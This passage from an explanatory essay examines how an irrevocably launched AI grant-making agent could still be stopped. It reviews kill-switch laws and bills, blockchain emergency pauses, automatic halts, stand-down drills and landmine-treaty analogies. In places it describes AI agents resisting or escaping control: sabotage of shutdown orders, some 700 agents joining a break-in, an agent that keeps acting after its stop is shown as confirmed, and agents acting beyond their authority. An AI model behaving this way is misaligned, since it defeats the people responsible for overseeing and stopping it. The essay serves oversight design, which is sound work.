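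Even this narrow duty may not last. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* says the change would remove the requirements, and a June 2026 draft opinion in the European Parliament also calls it a deletion. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* says instead that technical standards would replace the requirements. Negotiations over the wider Data Act amendments were continuing in July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, and Article 36 was still in force then.

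No U.S. rule requires the developers of powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene, Ted Lieu's office said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules requiring companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down.

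The department could also order a shutdown after a serious incident. Under the bill, incidents include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

Fines would run up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. A company that sold access to a system it couldn't stop could owe up to $730 million a year for lacking a switch. That should deter most companies before a launch, but after one, the fines would add up and still no one could stop the system.

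The bill would not cover the grant-making agent. It applies to companies that offer AI through a hosted service or something similar, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and used a model that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It also exempts AI used only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. The developer of the launcher's open-weight model might be covered if it also sold hosted access on that scale, but it couldn't shut down her copy. The bill's reach could change, because the department would have to update the definitions every year and consider how companies release their weights. The House sent the bill to the Homeland Security Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 9917 (119th) Legislative Design*. It was still under consideration in mid-September, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are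 lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, has a similar bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. He said that under the bill, any advanced AI model sold in the United States has "got to have a kill switch", and that companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. On September 16 he tried to speed the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul blocked the attempt by objecting (A News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul wondered whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks instead. The Senate could still take up the bill through its ordinary process.

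| Duty | Who has it | When they could obey it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: build in human oversight | Makers of high-risk AI | Before launch | Law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26: suspend a risky system | Organizations that use high-risk AI | After launch, if somebody kept a stop | The same |
| Data Act, Article 36: include a way to end a smart contract | Businesses that sell or deploy smart contracts for data sharing | Before launch | In force in July 2026, but perhaps not for long |
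| AI Kill Switch Act: keep the ability to shut down | Very large providers of hosted AI | Before launch | A bill in a House committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act: obey an emergency order | The same companies | After launch, if they kept the ability | The same |
| AI Emergency Button Act: install a kill switch | Sellers of advanced AI models | Before sale | A Senate bill, not passed |

Another Senate proposal, from Bernie Sanders, would ban AI with dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. The ban would apply before launch, but it too seems not to cover the grant-making agent, because nobody can send that agent a shutdown command for it to subvert.

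### Orders that nobody can obey

A court that orders the launcher to stop the agent may not believe that she can't. American courts usually don't jail someone for contempt if she is unable to comply, but they are less forgiving if she caused the inability herself. Stephan Jay Lawrence, a Florida investor, moved about $7 million into an offshore trust shortly before he lost a large arbitration, and later told a bankruptcy court that he couldn't get the money back. The judge thought he still had control of it. In 2002 an appeals court added that an inability he had created was no excuse, and he spent more than six years in jail.

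A court would probably treat the launcher more leniently because she gave up her off switch before any dispute and not to cheat anyone. It might also accept published code as proof that she has no control. Jailing her would then be pointless, since it would not stop the agent.

Rules that apply before a launch have a different weakness, because authorities can enforce them only if they know who launched the agent. Two members of the House announced another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on September 9. According to WLRN, it would have NIST, the US standards institute, write guidelines for organizations on how to track AI agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. A hosting company that followed the guidelines might at least know when a customer is an agent and whom to contact about it. But someone who wants to launch an agent anonymously could instead rent machines from a decentralized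 network whose members don't ask who their customers are.

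## Can an agent be safe from its launcher and still be stoppable?

A launcher can give up her own power to stop an agent without making it unstoppable, because other people can still hold that power. The playground applicant loses nothing if five other people can stop the agent from making new offers, as long as nobody can take back his $4,000.

Hu and colleagues, who interviewed builders of decentralized agents, write that a kill switch defeats the purpose of such an agent because it keeps humans in central control. This is a good objection to a switch that one person holds. It is weaker against a switch that works only if several independent people agree, and weaker still against a date in the code after which the agent can't spend. Hu and colleagues still call for "revocable constitutional safeguards" but leave the design to future work.

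### Between one switch and none

A launcher who wants to give up her own control of an agent but leave someone else able to stop it has at least seven designs to choose from, and she can combine them.

| Design | Who acts | What happens | Reason for irrevocability that survives | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission that expires | Whoever may renew it | Without renewal, the agent can't spend after a set date | The launcher can't take the money back early | Renewal becomes a habit, or a good agent ends because nobody renewed it |
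| Money in installments | A smart contract, on a schedule | The agent gets, say, one month's money at a time | The launcher can't interfere, and a censor has nobody to pressure | Donors pay the agent directly |
| Spending cap | A smart contract, at each payment | Payments above the limit don't go through | The same | A cheap grant can do harm, and the agent may open another account |
| Shared pause | For instance, any three of five key-holders | New payments stop | The launcher can't act alone, and the arrangement outlives her | Key-holders lose their keys, stop paying attention or give in to threats |
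| Delayed upgrade | Someone proposes a change, and others may object | The change takes effect after, say, 30 days | Nobody can change the rules overnight | It is too slow for an emergency, or nobody reads the notice |
| Automatic halt | Software, on a stated condition | The agent loses its permissions until somebody restores them | No human decides when to stop it | False alarms, or harm that the condition doesn't measure |
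| Court or arbitrator with a key | Someone affected applies, and a judge decides | The agent stops | The launcher can't act alone, and the arrangement outlives her | It is slow, and a bad government may control the court |

If nobody renews an expiring permission, the agent stops, but if nobody uses a shared pause, it keeps running. A launcher should therefore rely more on expiry if she expects her key-holders to lose interest, and more on the pause if she is afraid of a useful agent stopping by accident.

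Who can renew the agent also matters. If only the launcher can, she regains a slow off switch, because the agent ends when she doesn't renew it. If a committee can, renewal may become a formality. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026), a study of emergency powers on blockchains, cites Israel's state of emergency, which the country has renewed repeatedly since 1948.

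The code should check the expiry date at every payment. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents may make commitments beyond their current authority, often because the software checks that authority when a task begins but not when the agent acts. Without a check at each payment, an agent that started a two-year grant program on the last day of its term could keep paying for two years.

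Caps and installments need no human decision after launch. But a cap limits only the amount of money, and even a small amount can do damage, as the $4,000 garden that flooded the cellar did.

A delayed upgrade can repair an agent, whereas most of the other designs only limit or stop it. For example, the launcher might propose that the agent check each project's drainage, and the change would take effect after 30 days unless three of five key-holders objected. An applicant would have time to finish his playground under the old rules. But 30 days is far too long to wait if the agent is paying a thief.

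Giving a court a key would make the agent more like the trusts that English law accepts, because people it harmed could ask the court to stop it. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) describes an emergency-stop function that both regulators and developers could use. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registry of agents, computer chips that stop an agent when it is legally revoked, and software that blocks dealings with any agent outside the scheme. An unregistered copy could still run, but if most businesses joined the scheme, it would have few others to trade with. However, a government could use the same controls against the harmless reading teacher that Fred Wilson imagined.

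Several of these designs have counterparts in Hu and colleagues' interviews, including the human veto, the group freeze and Spore.fun's automatic kill switch. Three participants pointed to a cruder method, cutting off the services an agent needs. One said that most agents today "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access" (an API lets one program use another). Hu and colleagues also discuss Know Your Agent, a proposal that would let a compute network restrict or expel agents with bad records.

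### When people have used a pause

Blockchain projects have used emergency pauses for years, mostly against thieves. Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026. Some emergency mechanism could in theory have helped in 601 of them, and people used such a mechanism in 130 of those cases. They examined 52 cases closely and sorted them by who had the power to act.

| Who could act | Cases | Typical time to contain the loss | Average success |
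|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of key-holders, sometimes just one | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| A council with a limited mandate | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote or similar community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

The last column is weak evidence that votes work best. It averages only five cases, and in some of them someone had frozen the money before the vote. In May 2025, for example, thieves took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators quickly refused to process transactions from two addresses that held $162 million of it. A later vote, with 90.9 percent of the stake in favor, authorized recovering the frozen money.

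The times also understate the delay, because Elem and Talmon measure from the first credible alert, which may come long after the theft. After thieves stole $625 million from the Ronin network in 2022, six days passed before anyone noticed. *SoK* (2022), an older survey of attacks, found that 87 of 183 victims had an emergency pause, but only 51 used it within 48 hours and only one within the first hour.

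A theft from the exchange Balancer in November 2025 comes close to an experiment. Balancer's team could pause each pool of money only for a limited period, so that the pools would eventually run without anyone's control. This period had ended for an older type of pool, and the theft succeeded there. The team could still pause a newer type, and contained the loss by doing so after a monitoring service detected the attack.

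Elem and Talmon conclude that the power to pause should expire only after the code has passed stated security tests, such as a long period in which paid bug hunters find nothing critical. That is reasonable for fixed code, but an agent that keeps changing may never reach that point. For the grant-making agent, it would be safer to let the agent's permission expire while the power to pause it remains, which is the opposite of what Balancer did.

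Other cases show how pauses fail. In October 2024 thieves took $50 million from the lending service Radiant Capital. Its council contained the attack in just under two hours, but the thieves had got in through the shared keys, by compromising the devices on which developers kept them. When another blockchain, Sonic, froze a suspected thief's addresses within two hours, he still got 78.5 percent of the money out, because he had signed permission for a different address to move it. When validators halted all of BNB Chain in 2022 to contain a theft, they also interrupted everyone else's business.

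It also matters what the key-holders can do besides stopping things. After the Balancer theft, a seven-member group at the project StakeWise destroyed stolen tokens in the thief's wallet and issued replacements, recovering $20.7 million. The group could presumably have done the same to an honest user, and the team later started a vote to give up the power. The emergency committee at the exchange Curve has narrower powers. It can stop certain payouts, but it can't freeze deposits or withdrawals.

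Elem and Talmon summarize the choice in a formula for the expected cost of an emergency power:

K + Σ p × (T × D + B).

K is the cost of people's distrust of the power, which arises even if nobody uses it. For each kind of incident, *p* is its probability, D is the loss per hour, T is the time needed to contain it, and B is the one-time disruption from stepping in. They warn that K and B are aids to thinking and can't be measured with much confidence. They ran an automatic word-scoring tool over 271 online posts about emergency interventions, and the average score was almost exactly neutral. This is only slight evidence that such powers don't put people off.

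The formula still shows why a slow pause could suit the grant-making agent. A thief can empty an exchange within minutes, so D is very large and a committee that takes a week to meet is nearly useless. But if a contract limits the agent to $4,000 a month, a week's delay can cost the fund at most $4,000, or $8,000 if the week spans two months.

### Halts that nobody has to press

Software can react faster than any committee. Allen and colleagues argue in the IC3 survey that an agent's bad reputation comes too late, since the harm has already happened and blockchain payments are final. They suggest spending caps and limits on the rate of transactions, which would apply before anything goes wrong. They also suggest circuit breakers, which would automatically suspend an agent's permissions if it suddenly spent much faster than usual or departed from its declared behavior, much as stock exchanges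 halt trading when prices move wildly.

*AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of rules for economies of agents, sets numerical thresholds for such a halt. It would freeze an agent whose reasoning strays more than two standard deviations from its assigned task and limit an agent to 40 tool uses per task. Human adjudicators could change these thresholds.

A threshold of two standard deviations would produce many false alarms. If a healthy agent's deviations followed a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of its decisions would cross the threshold in one direction by chance. An agent that made 48 independent decisions a year would then have about a 67 percent chance of at least one false alarm that year. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real faults.

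People may also set off a halt on purpose. An applicant the agent had turned down could flood it with messages until it reached its limit. MakerDAO, a lending project, has retired its procedure for shutting itself down completely. Elem and Talmon mention the risk of malicious triggering as one difficulty with such a procedure.

Allen and colleagues treat it as an open question which kinds of bad behavior these mechanisms can prevent. A sudden rise in spending is easy to measure, but the agent's preference for applicants who know the right phrases might not show up in any number its launcher thought to monitor. An automatic halt is therefore a poor substitute for people who read some of the applications.

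### Stand-down drills

An organization can't know whether it can stop its agents until it tries. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organization tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and ceased all activity. Agents would have to pass the drill before they got access, and the organization would also have to test them as a group. In the Hugging Face break-in, roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

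In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky explains how a network company could run such a drill. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated jobs, including a notice waiting to go to a supplier and a queued account update, then withdraws permission halfway through. An independent check establishes whether the waiting jobs stopped, the agent's login details no longer work, and any tasks it had passed to other programs ended. A green light on a dashboard doesn't count as proof. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* imagines a military system whose main screen confirms an order to stop while a second agent keeps redirecting shipments.

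These proposals come with no results from actual drills. US agencies have endorsed part of the idea. On October 16, 2026, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for organizations that train and test advanced agents. The practices include drills and outside auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They also call for organizations to confirm that their shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

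A drill tests whether the key-holders have the access they need to stop an agent, so it can be used even if the agent may not cooperate. A launcher could run one with play money on a test blockchain. She would let the agent approve a grant, have the key-holders pause it, and check that the payment never goes out, even if the compute network restarts the agent on another machine. She or the key-holders would have to repeat the drill every year or so, because a successful test in month 1 doesn't show that anyone will still have a key in month 30.

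Even a stop that works perfectly doesn't reach everything. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system, and that a company's control over its own service doesn't extend to every copy of a model elsewhere.

### What the landmine treaties require

Governments have already set rules for devices that nobody can call back. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), part of an international treaty on conventional weapons, allows landmines dropped from aircraft but limits how long they may keep working. When an army delivers anti-personnel mines from a distance, at least 90 percent must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

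Hand-laid mines must meet the same limits unless the army marks and fences the area, keeps watch over it, and clears the mines before leaving. An army can therefore use either mines that stop working on their own or mines that people supervise. The launcher of the grant-making agent arranged neither an automatic shutdown nor human supervision.

The protocol requires that the battery or other component run out irreversibly. Her agent also stops when its money runs out, but anyone can top up its wallet. An expiry date that donations can't extend would be a closer match.

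The protocol also holds an army responsible for the mines it has used, and requires it to record where they are and when they will destroy themselves. If someone else now controls the area, the army must offer them help with clearing the mines, as far as they allow it. A launcher could similarly publish the addresses of her agent's accounts and contracts, so that other people would at least know what to look for.

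The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of all anti-personnel mines, including those that destroy themselves. Its preamble, which appears in *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II* (National Academies Press), mentions the hundreds of people whom these mines kill or maim every week, mostly civilians and especially children. A mine that destroys itself within 30 days can still kill or maim a child who steps on it on the third day. Most countries have joined the convention, but the United States, Russia and China have not, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because of the threat from Russia.

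A time limit makes sense when most of the danger comes from how long a device stays active, but a ban makes more sense if even one day of it is unacceptable. A neighborhood grant fund is far less dangerous than a mine, so a time limit seems enough for it. A ban would be much more appropriate for an unstoppable agent that controls chemical equipment or looks for computers to break into.

### The grant-making agent with a stop

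The launcher of the grant-making agent could have combined several of these designs. Suppose she puts her $120,000 into a smart contract that nobody, including her, can empty. The contract pays the agent at most $4,000 a month to cover both grants and running costs. Payments stop after 12 months unless three of five key-holders renew the arrangement for another 12. Any three of them can also pause it at any time.

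The launcher is not a key-holder, but she appoints the first three, who are a librarian, an accountant and a lawyer. Past applicants choose the fourth, and people who live near the projects choose the fifth. If a key-holder dies or resigns, the others can appoint a replacement after 30 days' notice.

The key-holders' power is narrow, like that of Curve's committee. They can't choose grants or pay themselves. When the agent offers $4,000 for a playground, the contract sets that money aside, and a pause doesn't affect it. If the agent is no longer running when the work is finished, the key-holders decide only whether the applicant did the work. If the agent's permission expires, or a pause lasts six months, the remaining money goes to a charity that the launcher named at the start and that has no connection with her or the key-holders. She would therefore gain nothing by persuading the key-holders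 to stop the agent, which should reassure applicants.

At least three of the five have to be available for a pause to work. If each is available with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of that is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

With *p* at 70 percent, it is about 84 percent. The same formula gives the chance that a corrupt majority forms. If each key-holder has a 10 percent chance of giving in to a bribe or threat, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single key-holder. Both results hold only if the key-holders act and fail independently of one another. Five close friends who store their keys on the same brand of device might all fail together, and the theft from Radiant Capital shows that such devices do fail.

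The expiry date protects people even if nobody ever uses the pause. In the earlier calculation, an agent with a 1 percent monthly chance of a harmful change would do harm for an expected 51 or so of 120 months if nobody could stop it, and for 0.7 months if somebody halted it within a month. If the key-holders detect a bad agent only at the yearly renewal and then let it expire, the expected harm lasts about 4.6 months. If all five key-holders disappear on the second day, the agent can spend no more than $48,000 of the original fund before it stops.

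Compared with having an ordinary off switch, the launcher gives up the power to stop the agent by herself, change its rules and recover her money. She keeps a limit on what it can spend, a date on which it ends by default, and five people she can try to persuade. Compared with an irrevocable launch, she loses some protection from governments, because a court could order the key-holders to use their pause. She could choose key-holders in several countries to make that harder, but this would obstruct a justified order as much as an unjustified one. She also loses the assurance that the agent will continue even if no one takes an interest in it.

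Finding five people willing to hold keys may be the hardest part. The job is unpaid and could last for years, and a key-holder who ignored a warning might have to explain that in court. The launcher could pay each of them $50 a month, but that would take $3,000 a year from a fund that was supposed to run without a committee.

The pause also has limits, whoever holds the keys. Anyone could copy the agent's public code and run it without the contract, although the copy wouldn't have the $120,000. The agent itself could open a second account and ask donors to send money there. The key-holders could warn donors about the copy or the second account but couldn't pause either.

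Suppose that by month 30 the five key-holders have renewed the agent twice, and it has spent $2,000 a month, leaving $60,000. The launcher tells them it has begun to favor applicants who know which phrases to use. They send it a few test applications, see that she is right, and three of them sign the pause before its next payment. If she had asked them to stop it because she had lost her job, they could have refused, and even if they had agreed, she wouldn't have received any money. The man with the flooded cellar could also write to the key-holders, one of whom he and his neighbors would have chosen.
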